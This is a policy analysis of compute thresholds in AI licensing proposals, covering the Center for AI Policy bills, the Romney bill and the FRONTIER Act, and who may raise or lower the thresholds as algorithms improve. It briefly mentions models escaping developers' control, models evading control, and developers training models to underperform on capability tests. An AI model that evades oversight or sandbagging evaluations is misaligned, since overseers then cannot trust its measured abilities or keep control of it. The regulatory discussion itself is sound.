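# Who May Change the Compute Thresholds in AI Licensing Proposals as Algorithms Improve

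## How licensing drafts sort AI models by training compute, and why the line goes out of date

Under an AI licensing regime, a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain AI models. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several such regimes because they fear that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control. Licensing every model would make no sense, since AI also includes weather forecasting software. Drafters therefore need a rule that companies can apply before building a model to determine whether it needs permission. They usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train the model.

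A compute threshold goes out of date because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, and ordinary commercial models keep getting bigger. A law that sets a threshold therefore needs a way to change it. Drafters disagree about who should have that power and whether whoever has it should be able to both raise and lower the threshold.

### What the number counts

Training a model means running a large amount of data through it while adjusting its internal values, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and co-authors, compares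 the compute used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 5,300 chips running for a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, would need about 530,000. Real chips run below their rated speed, so the true counts are higher.

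Drafters disagree about which operations to count. Developers usually start with one very large run, called pre-training, and then improve the result with shorter rounds of further training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because the later rounds usually added only about 1% to the total and because many downstream companies repeat them on the same model. The EU's AI Act counts the later rounds as well. By 2025 Heim had moved some way towards the EU's position. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote for the European Commission, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters. It also reported that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer models gain a good deal from extra computation when they answer a question.

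### Why drafters use it anyway

Licensing drafts sort models by training compute mainly because models trained with more compute tend to be able to do more. When developers increase compute together with data and parameters, the model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Compute is also practical to measure. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the quantity of data, and has good reason to, because the run is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, and for 10^25 at a tenth of that. After the run, the company that owns the data centre can confirm how much compute its customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and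 small firms.

Tests of what a model can do would be a better guide to danger, but they can't be used to decide whether a model needs a license before it is trained. A developer who wants to avoid regulation can also train a model to do badly on them. A compute threshold is much harder to evade, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model.

Training compute is a poor measure of risk because the links between them are loose. More compute tends to mean lower error, lower error tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy". They conclude that a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, should work as an initial filter that picks out models for the regulator to examine. Closer tests then determine what safeguards each model needs. Other laws also use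 rough filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts special duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, regardless of how those platforms work. Pistillo and co-authors also think compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter, and add that any such threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

### Four concern tiers and the permits

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, designed a licensing system around this idea. Its *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill that members of Congress may adopt in whole or in part. The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into concern tiers, each with its own duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the text clause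 by clause in *RTFB* and described the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, any system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| 2, medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, any system at or above 10^24 FLOP that doesn't belong higher up | Register the training plan in advance, then test every month |
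| 3, high concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier of AI development | Obtain permits |
| 4, extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set deployment requirements within 30 months |

This scheme uses compute only to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2. The other classifications depend on what the system can do. A Tier 2 developer tells the agency who is training the system, where, for what purpose and how much compute it will use at most. If the monthly tests show a score of 80% on any of the listed benchmarks (standardised tests of ability), the developer has to stop training and report, because the system now counts as high concern.

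Tier 3 has separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the finished parameters, which are all a thief would need to run a copy) and deployment. Each permit covers one system or collection of hardware, and a substantial change requires a new application. An applicant for a training permit must state the greatest capabilities it intends the system to have, why those would be safe, and how it expects them to develop during the run. It must also explain what it will do if they develop differently, up to halting altogether, commit to a compute budget and schedule, and describe its protections against the model escaping during training. A deployment permit depends on things like evidence that the system behaves as intended under plausible conditions, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. Three randomly chosen judges score the application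 within 60 days and can attach conditions such as outside audits or mandatory insurance. A developer who trains the model after being refused a permit commits a felony.

Mowshowitz supports the general approach but dislikes the scoring, because a company could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what score would be enough. He reads Tier 4 as close to a ban, because the draft's suggested criteria include mathematical proof that a system is safe, which nobody knows how to produce.

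The Future of Life Institute (2023), another advocacy group, published a table of safety levels in which 10^26 FLOP marks the level for "potential for major harm", a hundred times the figure at which Tier 2 begins in the Center's bill. The choice of threshold matters mainly because of the duties attached to it. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that the stricter the requirements, the higher the threshold should be, and registration with monthly tests is a much lighter burden than four permits.

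### Catching too little, catching too much

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when someone finds a better model design or training method, or a way to learn more from the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the Center's bill passes, a model needs 10^24 FLOP, exactly the bill's threshold, before it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If methods become ten times as efficient, 10^23 FLOP is enough, and a developer who uses twice that amount has a dangerous model at a fifth of the threshold. The initial rule classes that model as low concern, so the developer registers nothing and runs no monthly tests. As a result, the 80% trigger that would have moved the model into Tier 3 never applies.

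The developer in this example used the best methods available and wasn't evading the rule. To keep the threshold at the same capability, someone has to divide it by the efficiency gain, which here means lowering it to 10^23. In its comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, the legal research institute LawAI listed two other ways numeric thresholds can become obsolete. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, or use more computation after training. Both let a model do more than its training compute would suggest, so they are also reasons to lower the threshold.

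A fixed threshold also covers too many models as time passes. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010, so a threshold that once covered only a few of the largest models can soon cover ordinary models from mid-sized firms. Pistillo and co-authors counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 when they wrote. Hardware also gets cheaper, so each year more companies can afford a training run of a given size. All of them would have to register and test their models, and the regulator would have to read their submissions, leaving less time for the few models that deserve it. If the newly covered models turn out to be harmless, the remedy is to raise the threshold.

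The Center's figure was open to this objection from the start. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of mid-2024 at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, at least ten times above the point where Tier 2 begins, and Mowshowitz thought the number should have been higher. The bill does offer some relief through a fast-track form of under two pages for uses like fraud detection and weather forecasting, though it applies to permits. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill vetoed by the governor, used 10^26. SecurityWeek reported that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, defended that figure as a clear way to leave out models that on current evidence could not cause critical harm. In the same report, Yacine Jernite, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Both could be right, because a threshold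 high enough to leave out harmless models may also miss smaller models that are a concern.

They could be right because the two errors have different causes. Whether a line is too low or too high depends on where danger begins, which nobody knows precisely. If the dangerous capability in the invented case takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes, the line at 10^24 is a hundred times too low, and every model between the two figures gets attention it doesn't need. As methods improve, the requirement falls to 10^25 and then to 10^24, and the line becomes more accurate without anyone changing it. After that it starts to miss dangerous models. So people who agree that efficiency is improving can still disagree about whether to raise or lower the line now, depending on whether they think it began far too low or in the right place.

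Efficiency gains also give a reason not to lower the threshold. They bring powerful models within reach of more small companies and university groups, and Heim and Koessler point out that a lower threshold would put the full regulatory burden on these groups. The two treat the rate of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, for example because AI helps network defenders more than attackers, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay put, or even rise.

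The consequences of misclassifying a model also depend on what the law requires above the threshold. Under the Center's bill, the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and a test each month, but a dangerous model below the line gets no scrutiny at all. Where crossing the line means needing a permit, covering harmless models burdens developers far more, so the argument for caution about low thresholds is stronger.

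Drafters have four main answers to the question of who should move the line:

- Agency discretion lets the regulator change the number in either direction without a new statute, as the Center's 2024 bill would.
- Limited or reserved powers let the regulator move it one way only, or keep the decision for lawmakers; the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) has summarised section by section, would let an Under Secretary increase its compute threshold by rule.
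- Automatic adjustment writes a formula into the law, for instance a line that always sits at a tenth of the compute of the largest model yet trained.
- Expiry puts an end date on the rule or on the power to change it, so that lawmakers have to renew it or let it lapse.

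## The case for letting the regulator raise or lower the line

Supporters of agency discretion argue that Congress seldom reopens a statute to change a number in it. An agency that already receives training plans from developers will notice better methods before most legislators hear of them. Mowshowitz defends delegation on these grounds in his review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. He writes that people who count on going back to Congress for each detailed decision either doubt the threat, think Congress can keep up, don't mind the risk, or "have not met Congress". He is uneasy about how much power the Center for AI Policy would give the agency, but admits he doesn't know a better alternative.

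### What the 2025 clause allows

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy released a new model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It would create a Frontier AI Administration, whose staff would review independent audits of the largest general-purpose systems and could demand extra safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy them. The agency's head, the Administrator, could change certain thresholds without a new statute. The bill gives the Administrator "full power to promulgate rules" under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, including authority to "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in subsection 3(s) of the definitions. This is meant to keep the definitions adequate against major security risks as technology changes, and the bill gives improvements in algorithmic efficiency as an example of such a change.

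Section 553 sets out the American procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Suppose the line stands at 10^26 FLOP and a new training method produces the same abilities with a fifth of the compute. The Administrator drafts a rule that moves the line to 2 × 10^25 and publishes it. Developers, universities and anyone else interested send in comments. The agency considers them and issues a final rule, and the new line takes legal effect without a vote in Congress.

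An agency that replaced a number in a statute without express permission would be overruling Congress. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain in *Defining "Frontier AI"* (2023) that an agency usually writes definitions that make a statute's own terms more precise, but Congress can also authorise it to define a term further. Their example is a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the Administrator declares to be one.

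The clause names three definitions in an open-ended list: high-compute AI developer, high-performance AI chip and major AI hardware cluster. Including the hardware is sensible because chips get faster, so a definition of a high-performance chip goes out of date even if nobody improves training methods. Also, if the Administrator could lower the compute line but not the cluster definition, a developer might train a newly covered model in a data centre that nobody monitors.

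The clause's purpose, protecting people, loosely limits the Administrator's power to move the line. Lowering it to protect an established company from smaller rivals would fall outside that purpose. Raising the line fits the purpose less comfortably than lowering it. Suppose ordinary commercial models have grown past 10^26 and the Administrator wants to exempt them. "Update or modify" covers an increase, but sparing developers pointless paperwork isn't part of the purpose, so the Administrator would have to argue that the higher line still protects people adequately. That argument is often a good one, since a higher line frees staff to look at the models that matter. But a company asking for relief would have a weak case, because the clause has no provision against unnecessary coverage.

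The clause also does not limit the size of a change. One rule could move the line from 10^26 to 10^25, or to 10^22 if the Administrator could justify it. The clause sets no deadline for reviewing the thresholds, so the Administrator could leave them unchanged for ten years.

A separate difficulty is that the bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would rent roughly 1.4 × 10^27, or fourteen times the usual legal cut-off. Better algorithms can therefore bring a developer under the spending limit as well as the compute line. A dollar figure isn't obviously a "technical threshold", though it might count if it forms part of the definition of a high-compute AI developer. If it doesn't count, the Administrator could lower the compute line as far as the evidence allowed, and the bill would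 still exempt a company that reached a dangerous capability for $900 million.

### The argument over 10^26

In an online discussion in 2025, a critic complained that the Center's definitions weren't future-proof. The critic called the definition of a frontier AI model "extremely prescriptive" and noted that it used a threshold of 10^26 in some cases. The critic expected this fixed threshold to catch ordinary models as they grew and later, after an algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps to catch nothing. When someone suggested that Congress could pass another law, the critic replied that Congress rarely repeals legislation, which is why drafters usually write broad definitions and leave the technical details to the executive.

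Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, answered by quoting the clause and giving its page number. He thought it unreasonable to attack the bill for lacking a feature it had.

Green-Lowe was right on the narrow question. The critic wanted Congress to leave the technical details to the executive, and the clause does so and gives the critic's worry about algorithms as its example. However, "frontier AI model" isn't one of the three definitions the clause lists. If its threshold appears in subsection 3(s), the words "including but not limited to" cover it. If the threshold appears elsewhere, the Administrator would have to rely on the general power to make rules, which is a weak basis for changing a figure that Congress enacted. Adding the term to the list would remove the doubt.

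The clause also does more to address the critic's fear that dangerous models will fall below the threshold than the fear that many harmless ones will end up above it. It was written for breakthroughs that cause the first problem. In the second case, the Administrator may raise the threshold but has no duty to. The text doesn't show whether an Administrator would use the power promptly or well, and people who agree that someone must update the number still disagree about that.

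### The stronger powers in the 2024 bill

The Center's 2024 bill went further. Its drafters put the word "initially" before the 10^24 line, so they expected the number to change. Mowshowitz at first skipped sections 5 and 6, on rulemaking, because he took them for boilerplate, and relied on a summary by Google's AI model Gemini. The summary described flexible authority to update definitions, balanced by congressional review. He went back to section 6 after Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, quoted it and described it as an attempt to avoid any check from Congress or the courts.

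The main check at issue is the Congressional Review Act of 1996. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran 2026) explains that Congress can overturn an agency's rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. The agency may not then issue another rule "in substantially the same form". Congress used the Act once before 2017 and then 16 times in that year, the first of a new presidency. It was used then because a president is unlikely to sign a resolution overturning a rule made by an Administrator the president appointed. Unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override the president, the Act therefore works mainly on rules left by the previous administration.

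Section 6 of the 2024 bill would have loosened this check in two ways. One was to let the Administrator skip the 60-day delay that the Act normally imposes on major rules so that Congress can review them. The Administrator would have had to determine that waiting would leave a major security risk uncontained, and Congress could still have vetoed the rule afterwards. Mowshowitz found this reasonable, since some risks can't wait two months and he understood that courts could still review the determination.

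Mowshowitz objected to the other change, which he called "clearly shenanigans" and wanted removed. Under the bill, a new rule would count as different from a vetoed one if it varied at least one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If the Administrator lowered the line from 10^24 to 10^23 and Congress vetoed the rule, the Administrator could then issue a rule at 1.2 × 10^23, or even a stricter one at 8 × 10^22. The number could also stay at 10^23 if some penalty changed by 20%. That is a very small difference for training compute, where drafters argue about factors of ten. Combined with the power to skip the waiting period, the provision would let an agency put a vetoed rule back into force almost at once.

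The drafters did have a real problem to solve, though, because a veto under the 1996 Act has no end date. If Congress rejects a line at 10^23 because it would catch harmless models, and three years later better algorithms have made models of that size dangerous, the agency may be unable to propose the number again. A bar on similar rules suits a policy that Congress dislikes in principle, but it is a poor fit for a number that everyone expects to change. Mowshowitz proposed that an agency should flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again, or accept it if circumstances or minds had changed. That would solve the drafters' problem without letting the agency override the veto.

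The bill also made stricter definitions harder to challenge in court. If a rule made a definition stricter, a court could weaken it or set it aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the powers in the Act. Lowering a compute line makes a definition stricter, so a developer who challenged the change would have to meet that standard. A rule that raised the line had no such protection. One reader who commented on the review called section 6 "a sort of one-way ratchet" and said regulation doesn't usually work like that. Mowshowitz wasn't fond of the provision either, but he thought it narrow and its two exceptions reasonable.

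A yearly review added to the tilt. By 1 September each year, the Administrator had to check whether the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate and fix any that weren't. Mowshowitz wanted the test to be "adequate and necessary", so that thresholds that had stopped making sense would also get fixed. By his account, the review applied to high-concern thresholds, and the 10^24 compute line wasn't one of them. On a literal reading, the bill's only compulsory review would not have covered the number most exposed to better algorithms.

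On paper, the 2024 Administrator could raise or lower the threshold, but rules lowering it had stronger legal protection than rules raising it. The 2025 clause, taken by itself, is simpler and more even-handed. It uses ordinary notice and comment, and its purpose only mildly favours strictness.

### Gladstone AI's plan and the Romney bill

In its introduction to the 2024 bill, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center wrote that the bill corresponded to the fourth "line of effort" in the Action Plan of Gladstone AI, an American company. Gladstone had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs for the plan. The Center praised the plan but did not endorse every suggestion in it. Both groups therefore supported permits and a dedicated agency, but this doesn't commit either of them to the other's revision clause.

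In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The act would set up a review office in the Department of Commerce, which could prohibit a developer from deploying a model without enough protection against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were accessible to users in the United States and were either broadly capable or designed for work in those fields.

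This bill sets the 10^26 threshold in statute. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce sends Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models can do to create the listed risks. The definition applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on recommendations, which suggests that a new definition could replace it, but nothing in that paragraph gives a recommendation legal force. The head of the office may issue regulations, but only to carry out the oversight section, which doesn't contain the definition. If better algorithms halve the compute that a dangerous model needs, the Secretary can report this, but Congress would have to pass a law to change the threshold.

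Romney's bill improves on the Center's clause by requiring a review of the threshold every two years and naming the kind of evidence reviewers must use. But that duty applies only to the definition of a covered model. The bill also covers any data centre that can perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26 run in under twelve days at its rated speed. Nobody has a duty to recommend changes to the data-centre figure, whereas the Center's Administrator could update the equivalent one by rule.

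### The conditions that two lawyers would attach

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) give the fullest defence of updating in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on California's draft report. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published the comments, but the two speak for themselves and not for the Institute. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law may otherwise soon miss its targets. They also expect drafters to leave out an updating mechanism unless somebody champions it, and note that the final draft of California's SB 1047 had none beyond an adjustment for inflation.

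How much weight the claim deserves depends on how a law uses the compute line. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend pairing compute with capability tests. If a law applied such tests to every model, an outdated compute line would do little harm. The Center's 2024 bill required no tests below the line, so a wrong line would make the rest of the law ineffective, and their "perhaps" seems too cautious.

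They recommend a set of constraints to keep the updating power from frightening legislators, and the Center's 2025 clause meets some of them.

A statute should state the purpose and limits of future threshold updates. Arnold and Bernardo offer sample language that would extend updates only to models that are the most advanced to date in some domain or that substantially increase a named risk. They also suggest telling the regulator to exclude models it confidently believes pose little or no risk. The Center's clause states a purpose, but it sets a minimum level of protection without limiting coverage, so an Administrator could always argue that a lower threshold protects slightly better. Adding Arnold and Bernardo's exclusion would limit coverage and give developers a provision to cite when they ask for a higher threshold.

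The statute should specify the data, tests and public input that go into an update. Notice and comment supplies the public input, but on data and tests the Center's clause offers only "changes in the technical landscape", with algorithmic efficiency as an example, and doesn't tell the Administrator how to measure them. One developer might measure efficiency by the compute needed to match an old model on a standard test, and another by the compute needed to help someone with a pathogen. These measures could give very different answers, and the clause would permit either. Romney's proposal at least specifies which abilities count, since it ties any change to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities.

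The clause falls short on regular reviews. Arnold and Bernardo want reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures and timelines, plus the ability to act quickly between them. The clause lets the regulator act at any time but never requires it to. The drafters could easily have adapted the 2024 bill's September deadline by extending it to the compute threshold.

*A competent updater with enough staff.* The Center did better on this. Its 2025 bill includes a team of government experts to follow trends in AI, and such a team would notice when the compute needed for a given ability fell. The 2024 bill let the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base pay in many posts. It is harder to judge whether the agency would have enough staff. The Center published a cost estimate with its 2025 bill, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), but an agency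 that issues permits will always have applications that look more urgent than a review of definitions. Mowshowitz noticed that the 2024 bill allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to meet its own 60-day limit for judging applications. He asked someone with experience of getting things done in politics to read the bill, and this reader thought it professionally drafted but objected most to building a new agency when an existing one could take on the work with less trouble. Reviewing thresholds would also be one item on a long list of duties under the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, as the LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

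The 2025 clause satisfies the notice constraint through section 553, but this makes changing the line slower. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a compromise in which Congress could use such a clause to authorise interim final rules, which take effect first and receive comments afterwards. After a sudden jump in efficiency, the Administrator could then lower the line at once and correct the number later. Whether ordinary rulemaking is fast enough without interim final rules can be judged from agencies' track records.

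### Overreach, capture and surprise

Most objections to discretion come from distrust of whoever holds the power. Chilson called the Center's 2024 bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. When he repeated his criticism in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, the Center replied in a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather forecasting models. This reply addresses what the bill would cover when it passed, but the fear of overreach is about what an Administrator might cover in year five.

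Arnold and Bernardo take that fear seriously. Their examples are a law about extreme risks that ends up governing everyday chatbots, and an update that multiplies the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. This could easily happen with a compute line. Pistillo and co-authors counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, which shows how many developers a single tenfold cut in the 2024 line could have brought in. The best reply is to limit the updates the law allows, through the purpose clause or a cap on how far one rule may move the number. A cap of a factor of ten per rule, for instance, would leave plenty of room for algorithmic progress and rule out a jump from 10^26 to 10^22. Neither limit would stop the agency from responding. But legislators may prefer to keep the power themselves. In 2025 California's lawmakers amended a bill called SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns,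 replacing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition with annual recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Jules Robins, who read the 2024 bill in response to Mowshowitz's public request, thought it impossible to design a framework that adapts to the unknowns of advanced AI without granting powers broad enough to risk overreach. That is probably true of permits and emergency orders, because nobody can list in advance what the agency will need to do, but it is less true of a compute threshold. The agency needs to change one number in response to one measurable trend, so Congress can limit that power more tightly than the statute's other powers.

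An agency captured by the companies it regulates can serve them by leaving the line where it is, though capture is usually pictured as raising the line until the big developers escape. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, an Administrator who does nothing relaxes the rules a little more each year, without a proposed rule, a comment period or press coverage. A power with no duty attached, like the one in the 2025 clause, allows this. A compulsory review makes it harder, because the Administrator has to publish a reason for leaving the number unchanged, and opponents can challenge that reason.

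The 2024 bill's safeguards also included Senate confirmation for its Administrator. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a leading AI lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worries about the revolving door but wondered whether this was too harsh. Excluding recent lab employees makes it harder to find competent people to update the threshold, because those who best understand how quickly training methods are improving tend to work at the labs. The bill's expert staff would have had to supply that knowledge.

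Politicians could also press the regulator to set the threshold so that it favours or burdens particular companies. The threshold applies to everyone, but few companies are near the frontier. Suppose three developers' newest models used 2, 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An Administrator who set the line at 4 × 10^26 would regulate exactly one of them. Critics already accuse the US government of putting this sort of pressure on AI companies by other means. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, described the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Notice and comment gives some protection, because the agency has to defend its number in public and a line drawn between rivals would raise questions. The two-sided purpose clause would help more, since the Administrator would have to explain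 why the models just below the line pose little risk.

Robins worried about the opposite failure. Robins thought the 2024 bill relied heavily on top officials embracing its spirit, and that some of its checks might hinder the officials who did. Robins liked that the bill gave a second person inside the agency legal standing to contest a head who wasn't cautious enough. This is a useful check against capture by industry, but it adds to the bill's preference for strictness and doesn't help a small developer who thinks the line is too low.

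Developers also complain about uncertainty. A company may rent chips for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, under a line at 10^26, and learn halfway through that the agency has moved the line to 10^25. It then has to find auditors and apply for a permit for a run it budgeted as exempt. Under the 2024 bill, whose rules could skip the waiting period, this could have happened with very little warning. The remedies are fairly simple: regular review dates, fixed timelines, and a rule that a new line applies only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. The 2024 bill already had a clause sparing existing systems. Under a start-date rule, a developer who hears that the line is about to fall can rush to begin a large run under the old one. The agency could limit that by applying the new line from the day it publishes its proposal, but developers would then get less of the notice they wanted.

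## The case for limiting the regulator to one direction or leaving the decision to lawmakers

Some drafters address fears of overreach and surprise by letting the agency raise the threshold, which releases developers from duties, but allowing only lawmakers to lower it, which extends those duties to new developers. Other drafters leave both decisions to the legislature.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, takes the first approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presents it as a national, risk-based framework. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two released in June.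 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The Act licenses auditors, not models, but its duties still depend on a compute threshold. Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report serious safety incidents. If it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, it must write and follow a public safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also let a government-licensed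 verifier assess its safeguards on an ongoing basis. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

A company must count as a frontier developer before it can count as a large one. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a company whose biggest model used 5 × 10^26 would leave the whole regime, however much money it had.

### What section 3(f) allows

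Under Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" the 10^26 compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds. The clause does not authorize the Under Secretary to lower any of them.

An increase must go through notice and comment. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, determine "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the determination and its basis on a Commerce Department website. A new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

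The bill's criteria for setting thresholds are broader than the Under Secretary's power to change them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model that evades control. The Under Secretary must also take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", the cost of training, inflation, and the effect of the change on certain regulated companies.

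Section 3(f) also mistakenly refers to the definitions by letter, as in "subsection (l)", although they are numbered. The references still work if each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, since l is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. A court would probably read the clause that way, and the sponsors could easily fix it.

### When the evidence calls for a lower line

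Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2026 a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute to be able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and that by 2029 better methods have cut this to 2 × 10^25. At the two-yearly review, the Under Secretary applies the criteria, which call for a threshold of 2 × 10^25, but has no authority to set it there.

The official can decline to raise the threshold and publish the reasons, which would amount to a government finding that the law misses dangerous models. Reporters and members of Congress could use that finding. But the clause doesn't require anyone to send it to Congress or to recommend a number. Senator Romney's 2024 bill, despite its weaknesses, required both.

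The criteria's wording, "shall set each threshold at the level" that fits the risk, is a weak basis for an official to claim the power to lower thresholds. The sentence granting authority and the sentence on reviews both mention only increases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes a power to "increase, by rule" and calls the Act's rulemaking authority narrow. A developer newly covered by a lowered threshold would sue, and would probably win.

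The mandatory half of the clause, which uses the word "shall," could still help developers who want a higher threshold. A developer of harmless models above the threshold could argue that the Under Secretary must raise it, because the criteria say to leave such models out. Nobody could make the equivalent argument for lowering it.

The official has one other power, over how compute is counted. The 10^26 total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification" of an earlier model, and the Under Secretary writes the criteria for substantial modification. Broad criteria would put some models over the threshold without changing it. I doubt this would have much effect, because the bill's own examples of substantial modification, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, use almost no compute.

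The emergency power doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers only frontier models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce couldn't suspend it under this Act, though other federal powers might apply.

The clause makes sense if the criteria govern only how far the Under Secretary may raise the threshold, so that algorithmic progress limits increases. An Under Secretary considering whether 10^27 is safe would see that the compute needed for dangerous abilities is falling, and would choose 3 × 10^26 or leave the threshold unchanged. The drafters may well have meant this. But under this reading, the Under Secretary can pursue the stated aim of covering the models that present catastrophic risk only while the current threshold is too low.

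The bill's definition of risk gives another reason to raise the threshold. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". If anyone can download a model that gives certain help, a new model giving the same help might add no risk as the bill defines it, and the threshold could be raised above that model's compute. It is unclear how far this argument extends, because a separate exclusion for public information does not cover information that people can get only from other AI models.

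### An increase that nobody can undo

Under the one-way rule, a careful Under Secretary will also look further ahead before raising the threshold, because only Congress can reverse an increase that turns out to be a mistake.

If a dangerous capability needs C compute today, methods improve by a factor of g each year, and no one can lower the threshold again for T years, the capability will need only C/g^T by the end of that period. That is the highest threshold an official can set today that will still cover the capability until it can be lowered.

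In another example with invented values, C is 5 × 10^27 and methods improve threefold a year. If the official can move the line both ways and reviews it every two years, T is 2. The highest safe line is then 5 × 10^27 divided by 9, or about 5.6 × 10^26, and the official can exempt every developer between 10^26 and that figure. If only Congress can lower the line and Congress takes four years, the divisor is 81 and the highest safe line is about 6 × 10^25. This is below the present line of 10^26, so a careful official can't raise the line at all, and some developers lose an exemption because of a limit that was supposed to reassure them.

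The result depends on g, the annual rate at which methods improve. If they improved by only 20% a year, the same four-year wait would still allow a threshold of about 2.4 × 10^27 operations. A less careful official might raise the threshold anyway, exempting developers and leaving the public with the risk. But as long as methods improve at all, the agency can safely raise the threshold further if it can later reverse the increase.

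The Under Secretary would also struggle to learn that the threshold had become too high, because developers below it file nothing. Their employees might know, and they could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, which is open to the public. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the bill, faults the July version for dropping the whistleblower protections in the June draft, since employees who told the government about a dangerous small model could then lose their jobs.

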